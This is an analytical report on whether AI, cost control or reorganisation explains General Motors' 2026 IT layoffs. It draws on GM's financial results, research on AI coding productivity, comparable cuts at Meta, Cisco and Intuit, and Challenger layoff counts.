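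GM had laid off more than 1,000 workers at the plant before the cobots arrived. James Cotton, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW) branch there, told Crain's Detroit that the cobots were "taking away jobs from people" and that members were disgusted. The union filed formal complaints under its contract and raised concerns about the safety of working so close to the machines. CarScoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off* repeated Cotton's remarks in June.

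GM spokesman Kelly described the cobots as part of a wider effort to add advanced technology. GM said the cobots improved safety and ergonomics and kept its operations "flexible and competitive". It also denied that they were meant to replace workers, according to Cars 108's *GM Adds Robots to Michigan Plant After 1,000+ Layoffs*, which took GM's position from the *New York Post*.

The numbers support GM's account of the layoffs that had already happened, since each of the 50 cobots would have to do the work of 20 people to replace 1,000. Weak demand for electric vehicles explains the layoffs much better, as GM had cut shifts at the plant and stopped production there several times.

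Cotton's objection is stronger if it concerns the jobs that might come back. If demand recovers and each cobot does one person's job on two shifts, GM would need about 100 fewer people than before. "Competitive" presumably refers at least partly to labour costs, so GM's explanation doesn't rule out such a reduction. Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, told Crain's that the labour hours needed to build a vehicle had fallen by about 50% to 70% since the 1980s. He thought the UAW would need stronger contract language on technology, and the subject is likely to come up in its 2028 negotiations.

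It's also unclear how much AI these robots use. GM said in 2025 that the cobots in its US plants would use "AI-powered learning", according to Wheelz.me's *GM Introduces New AI, Autonomous, and Computing Technologies for 2028*. But a robot can fit the same panel all day without AI, by repeating fixed movements. Nobody seems to have reported whether the robots at Factory Zero use AI or work this way.

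### Which of these uses affect the IT department?

Most of GM's uses of AI affect its IT department only indirectly. GM's IT developers have built simulations of crash and wind-tunnel tests in the past, but the new virtual wind tunnel came from its research staff. Tools like it may create work for IT, because someone has to store the training data and keep the computers running. It's unclear whether GM ran its 300 million hours of battery simulations in its own data centres or rented the machines.

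AI's share of GM's self-driving code doesn't establish why the company needed fewer traditional IT workers, though The Next Web argued that it was part of the reason. The autonomy team writes vehicle software, and speeding up its programmers doesn't reduce the number of people needed to maintain a payroll system. The figure does show that GM's management was comfortable with AI-written code, and IT programmers could use similar tools, but GM has published no equivalent figure for their work.

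Gemini runs on Google software, and GM's vehicle software teams handle most other functions in the car. Google's cloud AI also answers some OnStar customers, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. Customer service is closer to IT than in-car software is, and the IT work GM cut at Chandler included consumer support. But OnStar's advisers do a different job from the technicians who fix computer problems.

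The boundary is less clear in the factories. The IT department runs plant systems, but GM moved its central AI team to manufacturing engineering in November 2025, so either group could plausibly be responsible for software like PlantBrAIn.

The most relevant use of AI is within GM's IT department. The evidence for this comes mainly from GM's job advertisements and from two laid-off workers whom GM had encouraged to use AI. After the layoffs, GM was still advertising for people to build agents for office work and IT support. Some tools may already have been in use by 11 May, but much of the automation that could take over IT work apparently had not been built when GM made the cuts.

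## Was GM under financial pressure to cut jobs?

GM was making a lot of money when it laid off the IT workers, and thirteen days earlier it had raised its profit forecast for the year. It also faced billions of dollars in costs from tariffs, more expensive materials and its retreat from electric vehicles (EVs). The IT cuts could offset only a small part of those costs.

### The first quarter of 2026

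From January to March, GM had revenue of $43.6 billion, 0.9% less than a year earlier, according to its earnings filing, General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2026). Net income, its profit after all expenses, including interest and tax, fell 5.7% to $2.6 billion. Adjusted EBIT, its profit before interest and tax, excluding items it classes as one-off, rose 22% to $4.3 billion.

Much of the difference between the two measures comes from $1.1 billion in EV charges, which GM deducted when calculating net income but not adjusted EBIT. Adjusted EBIT is the better guide to how well GM's trucks and SUVs are selling, but GM still has to pay suppliers most of the money that adjusted EBIT leaves out.

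GM could easily pay its bills. At the end of March, its automotive business held $19.2 billion in cash and securities and had $16.3 billion of debt. Those figures exclude GM Financial, its lending arm, which borrows heavily to fund customers' loans.

### How a tariff refund raised the forecast

On 28 April GM raised its forecast of 2026 adjusted EBIT by $500 million, to between $13.5 billion and $15.5 billion. The increase equaled the amount GM expected to get back from the US government.

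The government charged some of its 2025 tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and GM counted its payments as costs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorise tariffs. GM concluded that it could reclaim the money and reduced its first-quarter costs by a net $0.5 billion, according to General Motors' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its fuller quarterly report. This raised profit for the quarter, and therefore for the year, by the same amount.

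The higher forecast didn't mean GM expected to sell more vehicles or run its factories more cheaply. Without the refund, first-quarter adjusted EBIT would have been about $3.75 billion, up 7.5% from a year earlier instead of 22%. Barra (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Letter to Shareholders* that this was still better than GM had expected. In a note under the letter, GM listed the timing and extent of the refunds among its risks.

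The refund was also only about a sixth of GM's 2025 tariff bill, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put at $3.1 billion in *GM expects $500 million in Trump’s tariff refunds*.

On the same day, GM cut its forecast for net income, the profit that belongs to shareholders, from between $10.3 billion and $11.7 billion to between $9.9 billion and $11.4 billion, mainly because of the new EV charges. It is therefore accurate to say that GM raised its profit forecast if "profit" means adjusted EBIT, but not if it means net income.

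### Tariffs, materials and chips

Even after the ruling, GM expected tariffs to cost it $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that GM would invest $10 billion to $11 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, about $5 billion of it to avoid tariffs by expanding American production of pickups and SUVs.

Jacobson, the finance chief, said in April that GM was also paying more for aluminium, steel, transport and logistics. GM now thought higher commodity prices could reduce its adjusted EBIT by as much as $2 billion in 2026, up from $1.5 billion, according to Transport Topics (2026). This helps explain why GM raised its forecast only by the amount of the refund, even though the quarter had beaten expectations.

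By October GM expected about $2 billion in added costs from commodities, logistics and DRAM, the memory chips that cars use in their screens and driver-assistance computers. If recent price rises lasted, they could cost it another $1 billion to $1.5 billion in 2027, according to AlphaSense's *General Motors Co Earnings* (2026), a summary of GM's third-quarter results.

GM expected to spend $1 billion to $1.5 billion less on warranty repairs in 2026 and to reduce its losses on EVs by a similar amount. Together, these improvements could cancel out the rise in material costs.

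### The retreat from electric vehicles

GM had invested in factories, tools and battery supplies for far more EVs than it could sell by late 2025. The US government had ended a $7,500 tax credit for EV buyers, as AP's *GM boosts full-year outlook as it foresees a smaller impact from tariffs* (2025) reported. The government had also eased emissions standards, so carmakers had less need to sell EVs to comply. Chapman (2026), in *GM hit with $6 billion in charges as EV incentives cut*, gave both changes as reasons for GM's losses.

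GM then wrote down equipment it no longer needed and negotiated settlements with suppliers whose contracts it was cancelling or shrinking. The totals for the resulting charges varied between news reports because they covered different periods and one included costs unrelated to EVs.

| Total | Period | EV charges | Other charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7.1 billion | October to December 2025 | $6.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
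| $7.6 billion | July to December 2025 | $7.6 billion | none |
| $8.7 billion | July 2025 to March 2026 | $8.7 billion | none |
| $11.2 billion | July 2025 to September 2026 | $11.2 billion | none |

The $7.1 billion figure is the easiest to misread because it includes $1.1 billion for legal costs and for restructuring GM's joint venture in China, according to the trade publication ESG Dive. Bloomberg's *GM’s EV Charges Balloon to $7.6 Billion as US Demand Craters* (2026) left out that amount and added $1.6 billion of EV charges from the third quarter of 2025. WardsAuto then reached $8.7 billion by adding the EV charges from the first quarter of 2026, which were also $1.1 billion but are unrelated to the Chinese venture.

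General Motors estimated the 2025 figure at $7.6 billion in early January, but its quarterly report put it at $7.9 billion, which would bring the total to $9.0 billion by March. GM may have added the other $0.3 billion when it finished its accounts.

The latest total for the charges is $11.2 billion, according to *726亿美元市值公司，要回购200亿美元，股价还大跌* (2026), an article on the third-quarter results by China's *Securities Times* (证券时报). GM said the charges were mostly complete by then. It expected to pay $7.4 billion of the total in cash and had already paid $4.6 billion. Most of the rest is lost value on things GM had already bought, which reduces reported profit but doesn't require another payment.

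Laying off IT staff would barely offset these losses. If the cuts saved $100 million a year, GM would need 74 years to recover the $7.4 billion.

### Layoffs at the EV plants

The retreat most directly affected factory workers. In October 2025, GM announced indefinite layoffs for about 1,200 people at Factory Zero in Detroit, which would go down to one shift in January 2026. About 550 more would lose their jobs at an Ohio battery plant run by Ultium Cells, GM's joint venture with South Korea's LG Energy Solution. About 1,550 others at battery plants in Ohio and Tennessee faced temporary layoffs while production stopped for roughly the first half of 2026.

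The roughly 1,750 indefinite layoffs were about three times the number of IT cuts, and their cause is much clearer. A plant that builds fewer EVs needs fewer workers, but GM needs payroll and dealer systems whether it sells petrol or electric cars. The drop in EV sales may have made GM's managers keener to save money across the company, but it didn't remove much of the IT department's work.

### What could the IT cuts save?

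GM doesn't seem to have published a savings target for the IT cuts or the pay of the people it laid off, so any estimate has to assume what each job cost. At $150,000 to $200,000 a year, including benefits and payroll taxes, 600 jobs would cost $90 million to $120 million a year, or about 0.6% to 0.9% of the adjusted EBIT that GM expected for 2026. If GM cut only 500 jobs, it would save $75 million to $100 million a year.

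GM's advertisement for a senior data engineer in Austin provides a rough check on the assumed range. It offered a base salary of $125,000 to $168,650. If benefits and taxes add 30%, the job would cost GM about $163,000 to $219,000, which is close to that range. Support technicians and staff in lower-wage countries probably cost less, so the actual saving may be nearer the bottom of the range, or below it.

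Severance would offset a large share of the first year's saving. Suppose the average worker got four months' salary, and salary made up three-quarters of the cost of each job. Including lump sums for health care, GM would pay about $24 million to $34 million. It would save $58 million to $77 million in employment costs from 11 May to the end of the year, for a net saving of roughly $35 million to $45 million in 2026. GM generally books severance when it tells people they are losing their jobs, so most of the expense probably fell in the second quarter.

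Over a longer period, the saving depends mostly on how many people GM hires. An AI engineer on a salary of $200,000 would cost about $260,000 with the same 30% added. The Autopian counted 83 IT openings at GM. If GM filled them all with such engineers, it would spend about $22 million a year and keep most of the saving. If it hired 350 to 460 of them, it would save nothing, even though its IT department would be smaller than before.

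### The second and third quarters

GM's results improved after the layoffs. In July it raised its forecast again (General Motors, *GM releases 2026 second-quarter results, raises full-year 2026 guidance*, 2026). Barra credited strong North American demand for pickups and SUVs (General Motors, *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders*, 2026). In October GM narrowed the forecast range without changing its midpoint.

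| Date of forecast | Adjusted EBIT for 2026 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| January | $13.0 billion to $15.0 billion | $14.0 billion |
| April | $13.5 billion to $15.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
| July | $14.0 billion to $16.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| October | $14.5 billion to $15.5 billion | $15.0 billion |

Even the lowest of these figures was more than the $12.7 billion GM earned in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *GM Sees Up to $2 Billion Profit Jump in 2026, More Buybacks* (2026). So GM had been expecting a better year since January, more than three months before it cut the IT jobs.

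General Motors' *GM releases 2026 third-quarter results and updates full-year 2026 guidance* (2026) reported revenue of $50.0 billion, a third-quarter record, and net income of $3.3 billion, up from $1.3 billion a year earlier. Adjusted EBIT was $4.1 billion for the quarter and $12.3 billion for the first nine months, which implies a little under $4 billion for the second quarter. The IT cuts can't explain much of these earnings, since they would save at most $30 million a quarter before the cost of new hires.

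GM's finances had weak spots. Adjusted EBIT in its international business fell 88% to $28 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *General Motors Q3 2026* (2026), so the company relied almost entirely on North America and its lending arm. The October forecast also implies adjusted EBIT of only $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion for the fourth quarter. GM expected to lose about 35,000 sales while it switched its factories to new pickups. Its shares fell more than 7% in premarket trading on the day of the results, which 证券时报 attributed to worries about the fourth quarter and rising costs.

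### The $20 billion buyback

On the same day, GM's board authorised the company to buy back up to another $20 billion of its own shares over several years. In a buyback, a company uses spare cash to buy shares from investors and usually cancels them, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. GM doesn't have to spend any of the $20 billion and has given no timetable. The full amount equals more than a quarter of GM's stock market value at the time, $72.6 billion.

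GM had just finished its previous share buyback programme. It bought $800 million of shares in the first quarter and had spent $6.3 billion by the end of October. That $6.3 billion was at least 50 times the estimated annual saving from the IT cuts. GM's $164 million first-quarter dividend also exceeded that saving. Muller reported that the company has spent more than $43 billion on buybacks since 2015.

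Laying off IT workers saved GM far too little to make a difference to the buybacks, so it would be wrong to conclude that GM cut the jobs to pay for them. The buybacks do show that GM could have afforded to keep these workers or spend a year retraining them, but it decided that it had better uses for the money.

### Distress, cost control or reallocation?

Financial distress is not a credible explanation for GM's IT cuts. The company had plenty of cash, rising adjusted profits and enough money left over to buy back shares.

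Routine cost control explains the job cuts much better than financial pressure does. In its first-quarter report, General Motors said it was focusing on an efficient fixed cost structure and on "managing overall global headcount". Fixed costs, such as office salaries, stay about the same however many cars a company sells. GM had been cutting its salaried workforce for at least three years, in both good and bad quarters.

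GM also had a recent reason to look at office costs. Selling, general and administrative expenses in its automotive business, excluding Cruise, rose about 10% from a year earlier to $2.07 billion in the first quarter. Some of the increase may come from work that GM took over from Cruise, since it is only 4% if the earlier figure includes Cruise. Over a year, the IT cuts would save a little over 1% of those expenses. Large companies often reach a savings target through many small cuts, and GM would have needed about 20 of this size to save the $2 billion it was taking out of its fixed costs in 2024.

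There is less financial evidence that GM was moving money within IT. Its job advertisements show it was paying for new skills, but GM doesn't publish an IT budget, and its accounts combine IT with engineering, advertising and other expenses. The cuts therefore look mainly like routine cost control, with an unknown share of the savings going to new hires. Reallocation would be the better description if GM's IT spending stayed level after the layoffs while the department shrank.

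## Did AI cause the job cuts?

GM has not said that AI caused the IT layoffs, and it declined to discuss the subject the day after they began. Some people think AI now does the laid-off workers' jobs, others think GM needs people with different skills to build AI, and others think the savings pay for AI. AI may also be just a flattering label for ordinary cuts.

The same layoff notice could fit any of these explanations. Suppose GM laid off four IT workers: a support technician because an AI agent now answers the technician's tickets, a database administrator to make room for an engineer who can build such agents, an analyst to free up money for AI software, and a project manager simply to save money. Suppose also that a manager attributed the last layoff to AI because that sounded better. A reporter could call all four AI layoffs, but AI took over only the technician's work, and the project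 manager would have lost the job even without AI.

GM laid off 500 to 600 people, so more than one explanation could be true.

### Had AI taken over the work?

American Machinist came closest to this view of GM when it inferred from the workers' remarks that AI would do more of the data work. The Next Web also partly attributed the cuts to AI-written code, but that code comes from the self-driving team, not the IT department.

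The best evidence would be the IT department's records from before 11 May. If AI had replaced support technicians, for example, the records might show AI agents closing a third of the requests that people had handled a year earlier. After the layoffs, the backlog would stay about the same, and GM wouldn't need contractors to clear it. GM has published no such records, and its later job advertisements suggest that much of the automation didn't exist yet.

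A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Ordinary AI coding tools may already have made GM's programmers productive enough for the department to manage with fewer of them, before anyone had built an agent. Two studies from 2026 help show how large that effect might be.

### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

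The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output 46% by April 2026. Output rose about 12% when developers started using the tools, and rose further as they kept using them.

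Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The age of the code matters for a department like GM's, which maintains dealer, factory and accounting systems, many of them presumably old.

If AI let each programmer make 12% more changes, a team could make the same number of changes with about 11% fewer programmers (1 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.89). GM reportedly cut a similar share of its IT department, but this isn't evidence of a connection, because many IT workers don't write code and GM hasn't said how much AI increased its programmers' output.

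The extra code also made more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, though that rate is only a rough measure of quality.

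An IT department that adopted AI in this way would need reviewers who know its systems well enough to notice when a plausible-looking change would break something. Laying off experienced programmers could leave it short of those reviewers just as the amount of code increased.

The company offered unusually good conditions for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. He and colleagues treat its results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the 46% may partly reflect differences in their motivation or workload. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Without knowing which group GM's IT staff resembled, no one can work out from this study how many of them GM could spare.

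### More code, but few extra releases

Code is only useful once people can run it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code became software people could run. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared what each developer did after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active developer did after the same week a year earlier.

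The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
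| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that AI speeds up coding, but people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide when the program is ready to release.

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so neither can easily replace the other. A simplified version of their model is Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where Y is finished software, A is the code written and H is the human work of checking and releasing it. All three start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises only to about 1.24. Even unlimited code could not raise Y above 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why a large increase in code can produce a modest increase in software.

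At GM, someone who changes the system dealers use to order parts would still have to test it on real orders, agree on a date for the switch and help dealers who have trouble with it. If AI speeds up only the programming, GM can't safely lay off the people who do the rest. This counts against the idea that faster coding alone made a tenth of the department unnecessary.

Still, a 30% gain would let GM release as much software as before with about 23% fewer developers (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77). Whether a company uses AI to produce more or to employ fewer people depends on how much new software it wants, and IT departments usually have a long list of requests.

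The result may not apply to GM's IT department, because Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that companies write for internal use. They also found that although more new apps appeared in four large online stores, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. An internal payroll program doesn't have to find customers, but it may have to work with systems that are decades old, which creates a different bottleneck.

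### Employment in occupations exposed to AI

To study AI's effect on employment, researchers pick out occupations whose tasks AI can do, such as programming, and check whether employment in them falls faster than in other occupations. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 4 December, said several such studies had found no mass unemployment so far. It added that large companies had relatively high layoff rates after adopting AI, and that people early in their careers were affected more. It didn't name the studies, so it's hard to judge how strong these effects are.

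Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, rejected the idea that AI was already taking over large numbers of jobs. "We are not seeing that in the labor data," she said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

This makes it less likely that AI replaced the workers in any particular layoff, but it doesn't show what happened at GM. A loss of 600 jobs is far too small to show up in national data, and AI could replace a whole team at one company while employment in the occupation stayed level. The stronger effect on early-career workers also doesn't obviously match GM's cuts, which affected people at many levels of seniority.

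### Did GM need different skills?

In a skills swap, GM would be laying people off because they lacked the skills to build or use AI systems, not because AI could do their jobs. The Next Web stated this view most firmly, writing that GM was replacing workers "whose expertise no longer fits" with AI specialists and was not cutting jobs to save money. It gave no source for either claim.

Bloomberg described the cuts as an effort both to trim costs and to make room for people with other technology skills. It attributed the number of jobs and the timing to unnamed sources, but not the motives, which may have come from the same people, GM or someone else. Even so, Bloomberg's account is more convincing than The Next Web's, since a company can replace some of the workers it cuts and save money by not replacing the others.

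The *Detroit Free Press* reported that GM wanted to reorganise around different skills and reduce overlap. This is the closest thing to an explanation from GM, but the company's emailed statement mentions neither aim.

The best test for a skills swap would be to compare the jobs GM cut with the jobs it filled over the following year. If GM cut 150 server administrators and hired 120 cloud engineers, for example, that would be strong evidence of a swap. It would also help to know whether managers assessed people's skills before choosing whom to lay off. GM's job advertisements show that it wanted AI and data skills before and after May, but not which skills the laid-off workers lacked. The 83 IT openings that The Autopian counted were far too few to replace those workers one for one.

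Even if GM replaced every worker it cut with someone who had different skills, AI would not be the only cause. GM was also looking for data and cloud engineers, whom companies wanted long before the current AI models existed. GM might well have replaced a server administrator with someone who runs rented servers even without AI.

### Did the savings pay for AI?

The Next Web also wrote that GM and Meta were spending the savings from their cuts on AI infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that GM wasn't cutting jobs to save money. It may have meant that GM planned to spend the savings rather than keep them as profit, but it offered no evidence of that.

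Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, has made the same argument about companies in general. According to the exchange operator CME Group, he said of April's job cuts that even where AI wasn't replacing individual jobs, the money for them was going to AI.

The claim is hard to test because a company pools its money. GM could say that the same $100 million paid for AI software, a new pickup or part of a share buyback. To show a connection, GM would need something like an internal budget in which it approved an AI project on condition that the IT department cut its payroll. GM has published no such document.

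Savings from the job cuts could plausibly cover the cost of AI tools. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, tools for 5,000 people would cost about $51 million a year. GM's IT cuts might save $75 million to $120 million a year, before the cost of any new hires. Most IT workers would probably use much less AI than full-time programmers, though, and GM's actual spending is unknown.

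AI budgets are growing quickly elsewhere too. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on AI agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026. An IT manager who has to pay for these tools has an obvious reason to consider cutting jobs, but could also cancel old software or ask for a larger budget.

### The May cuts at Meta, Cisco and Intuit

Three large technology companies also made or announced cuts in May 2026, and they explained themselves in more detail than GM did.

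| Company | Jobs cut | Share of staff | Stated reason | What it said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 500 to 600 | Over 10% of IT, under 1% of all salaried workers | Transforming its IT organisation | Nothing in its statement |
| Meta | About 8,000 | 10% | Efficiency and offsetting other investments | It was moving 7,000 workers to AI-related jobs |
| Cisco | Fewer than 4,000 | Under 5% | Moving investment to areas of stronger demand | It would invest in employees' use of AI |
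| Intuit | About 3,000 | 17% | A simpler organisation | It was investing in AI, but not replacing anyone through automation |

Meta is the clearest case of a company cutting jobs to help pay for other spending. Its head of human resources, Janelle Gale, wrote in a memo on 23 April that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to offset heavy spending on AI. Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 open jobs.

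The savings could cover only a small part of that spending. The Next Web put Meta's AI spending at $135 billion. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost $400,000 a year, cutting them would save $3.2 billion, or about 2.4% of that. The layoffs might still make the spending easier to defend to investors.

Meta also moved far more people into AI work than GM is known to have. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported that the 7,000 workers would join new groups working on products such as agents and apps. Gale expected smaller teams to be more productive. Many of the Meta workers probably had software skills that were easier to transfer than a GM support technician's. Still, Meta's decision shows that a company can change what its staff work on without replacing all of them.

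In an email to staff, Chuck Robbins, chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, emphasised that the company was moving money between parts of the business, cutting jobs in some areas while investing in chips, optical equipment, security and its employees' use of AI. Like GM, Cisco was doing well at the time, with record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion. It offered departing workers a year of its training courses, including courses on AI, and help finding jobs inside or outside the company.

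Layoffs are a slow way to raise money for AI. Human Resources Online reported that Cisco expected its restructuring to cost up to $1 billion before tax, mainly in severance and other one-off costs. That is around $250,000 for each of 4,000 jobs, which could take about a year of savings to recover.

Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, told employees that its job cuts would free resources for AI but that it was not replacing anyone through automation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026). Chief executive Sasan Goodarzi told investors that Intuit wanted fewer layers of management and fewer jobs devoted to coordination, MarketBeat reported. Intuit was also removing roles that became duplicates when it combined TurboTax with Credit Karma, its personal finance service.

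Intuit (2026) forecast $300 million of restructuring charges for the next quarter. Its shares then had their worst fall in more than two decades, but Bloomberg's *Intuit Suffers Worst Plunge Since 2003 After Announcing Job Cuts* (2026) noted that TurboTax sales had also been disappointing, so it is hard to tell what investors thought of the layoffs.

None of these three explanations is a claim that AI had taken over the jobs. Oracle, a business software company, went further, stating in a regulatory filing that its use of AI had contributed to job cuts and might lead to more, according to *Is AI behind layoffs?* (Pavithran, 2026), which drew on a Reuters report. Oracle's workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. The filing doesn't show how much of that 21,000 drop was due to AI, and Oracle was also spending heavily on data centres.

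It is plausible that GM wanted to move money towards AI, since Meta, Cisco and Intuit all described doing something similar. But those three companies sell technology, and AI changes what their customers buy. GM's IT department supports a company that mostly sells trucks and SUVs, so the other companies' reasons are only indirect evidence about GM's.

### Was AI a favourable label for ordinary cuts?

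Companies have a reason to blame layoffs on AI even when the connection is weak. Doing so can make them look modern, and it lets them avoid blaming costs, which can suggest they are in trouble. Helen Poitevin, an analyst at Gartner, said "many CEOs turn to layoffs to demonstrate quick AI returns," which she thought was a mistake.

The accusation doesn't fit GM's public behaviour very well, because GM didn't mention AI in its statement on the layoffs. The list of AI skills in the news came from an unnamed person who spoke to TechCrunch. GM may have authorised that person to speak, which would have let it benefit from the AI label without having to defend it, but there is no evidence that it did. Journalists also had a reason to emphasise AI, since hundreds of IT layoffs at a carmaker would otherwise have been a fairly routine business story.

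GM could also have deliberately avoided attributing the layoffs to AI. Its factory union was already objecting to robots, and saying that AI was replacing office workers might have made that dispute worse. So GM's silence isn't good evidence that AI had nothing to do with the layoffs.

There is better evidence that the cuts were ordinary. GM's salaried workforce, including Cruise, shrank by roughly 330 people a month in 2024 and 2025, so the 600 IT layoffs equaled less than two months of that decline. GM had attributed its earlier cuts to sites, structure and cost, and the same reasons could also explain these.

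Human Resources Director suggested a useful test: whether a company can name the work it is redesigning or the skills it is building. If it can't, its plan looks much like plain cost cutting. GM's statement fails this test, but its job advertisements do better, describing in detail office processes it wanted to automate. Neither the statement nor the advertisements connect those projects to the people GM laid off.

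### How many layoffs do employers blame on AI?

GM made its cuts in May 2026, when US employers blamed AI for more layoffs than in any previous month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report May 2026* (2026) counted 97,006 announced job cuts that month. Employers attributed 40% of them (38,579) to AI, up from 7% in January.

The firm compiles layoff announcements and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. It draws on state labour departments' data on mass layoffs, according to CME Group. It doesn't check whether AI did the work, or whether the employer would have cut the jobs anyway.

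The categories for May add up exactly to the total, so the firm must count each cut under only one reason, even when a company has several. GM's layoffs might belong under "Restructuring" (9,942 cuts in May), "Cost-Cutting" (3,765) or "Artificial Intelligence". The firm also has a separate category for automation through a "Technological Update", with 1,353 cuts from January to May, and it's not obvious which cuts belong there rather than under "Artificial Intelligence".

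It is unclear whether the firm counted GM's layoffs. If it did, it must have assigned a reason to most of them, because it listed only 205 cuts in May under "No Reason Provided". If it counted all 600, they would make up about 16% of the 3,807 car industry cuts that month. They would make little difference to the AI total, since 600 jobs are less than 2% of it.

The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI changed sharply after May. It was only about 8,700 from August to October combined, then 20,992 in November alone, according to the totals in Human Resources Director's October report and its *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). AI's ability to replace people can't have fallen and risen that much within a few months, so a few large announcements probably account for most of the change.

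Some announcements also cover cuts planned over many years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and gave AI as one reason. Counting such a plan can raise a single month's total long before most of the workers leave.

In the first eleven months of 2026, 142,393 announced job cuts were attributed to AI, about 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Yet total cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Much of that fall came from government, which had made huge cuts in 2025, but cuts elsewhere also fell by more than a fifth.

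If AI were causing many additional layoffs, the total would be more likely to rise. The figures fit better with employers blaming AI for some cuts they would once have blamed on the economy or restructuring. But the figures don't prove this, because other causes of layoffs may have weakened at the same time.

### Do companies that cut jobs get more from AI?

Gartner surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. All worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents, intelligent automation or autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Organisations that reported high returns from the technology had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those that reported modest gains or losses.

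Fortune (2026) reported that many companies had reduced their workforces regardless of how far they had adopted AI. This is evidence against the idea that companies cut jobs because AI has succeeded. If AI's success were the main reason for layoffs, the companies getting the most from it should have cut more.

But the survey can't show how much AI contributed to the cuts. It left out companies that weren't using these technologies, so it can't establish whether 80% is unusually high. The executives also judged their own companies' returns, and a company that had recently cut jobs might not have seen the benefits yet. Gartner sells advice on managing this kind of change, so it has an interest in the conclusion that companies should invest in skills and new ways of working.

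The survey is a reason not to treat GM's layoffs as a sign that its AI projects were working. GM could have cut the jobs before those projects produced anything, or even if they never did.

### Overlapping jobs and offshoring

GM may simply have been cutting duplicate jobs. The *Free Press* reported that reducing overlap was one of the company's aims, and recent changes could easily have created some. GM had closed its Roswell IT centre and moved some of the work, merged the technical work of its robotaxi subsidiary with its own, and lost the executive who ran its company-wide data teams. Both laid-off workers who spoke to CNBC said their units had recently been restructured.

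Intuit gave a similar reason when it combined two of its businesses. Organisation charts from before and after May could show whether GM merged teams that did the same task, but GM hasn't released any. If overlap was the main reason, AI may have had little to do with those cuts, even if GM later spent some of the savings on AI.

There is very little evidence that GM offshored the work, meaning that it moved the work to a country with lower wages. GM said it was eliminating jobs "globally", which suggests that it was cutting jobs abroad as well as in the United States. It could still have cut staff in one foreign country while hiring in another, or given the work to an outside contractor.

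GM's advertisements for AI and data jobs in Austin and Warren don't rule out the possibility that it moved the laid-off workers' jobs abroad, because companies are more likely to offshore routine support and maintenance than the design of new systems. Foreign job listings for the same work would be better evidence, as would a new contract with an IT services company like those GM largely replaced with its own employees after 2012.
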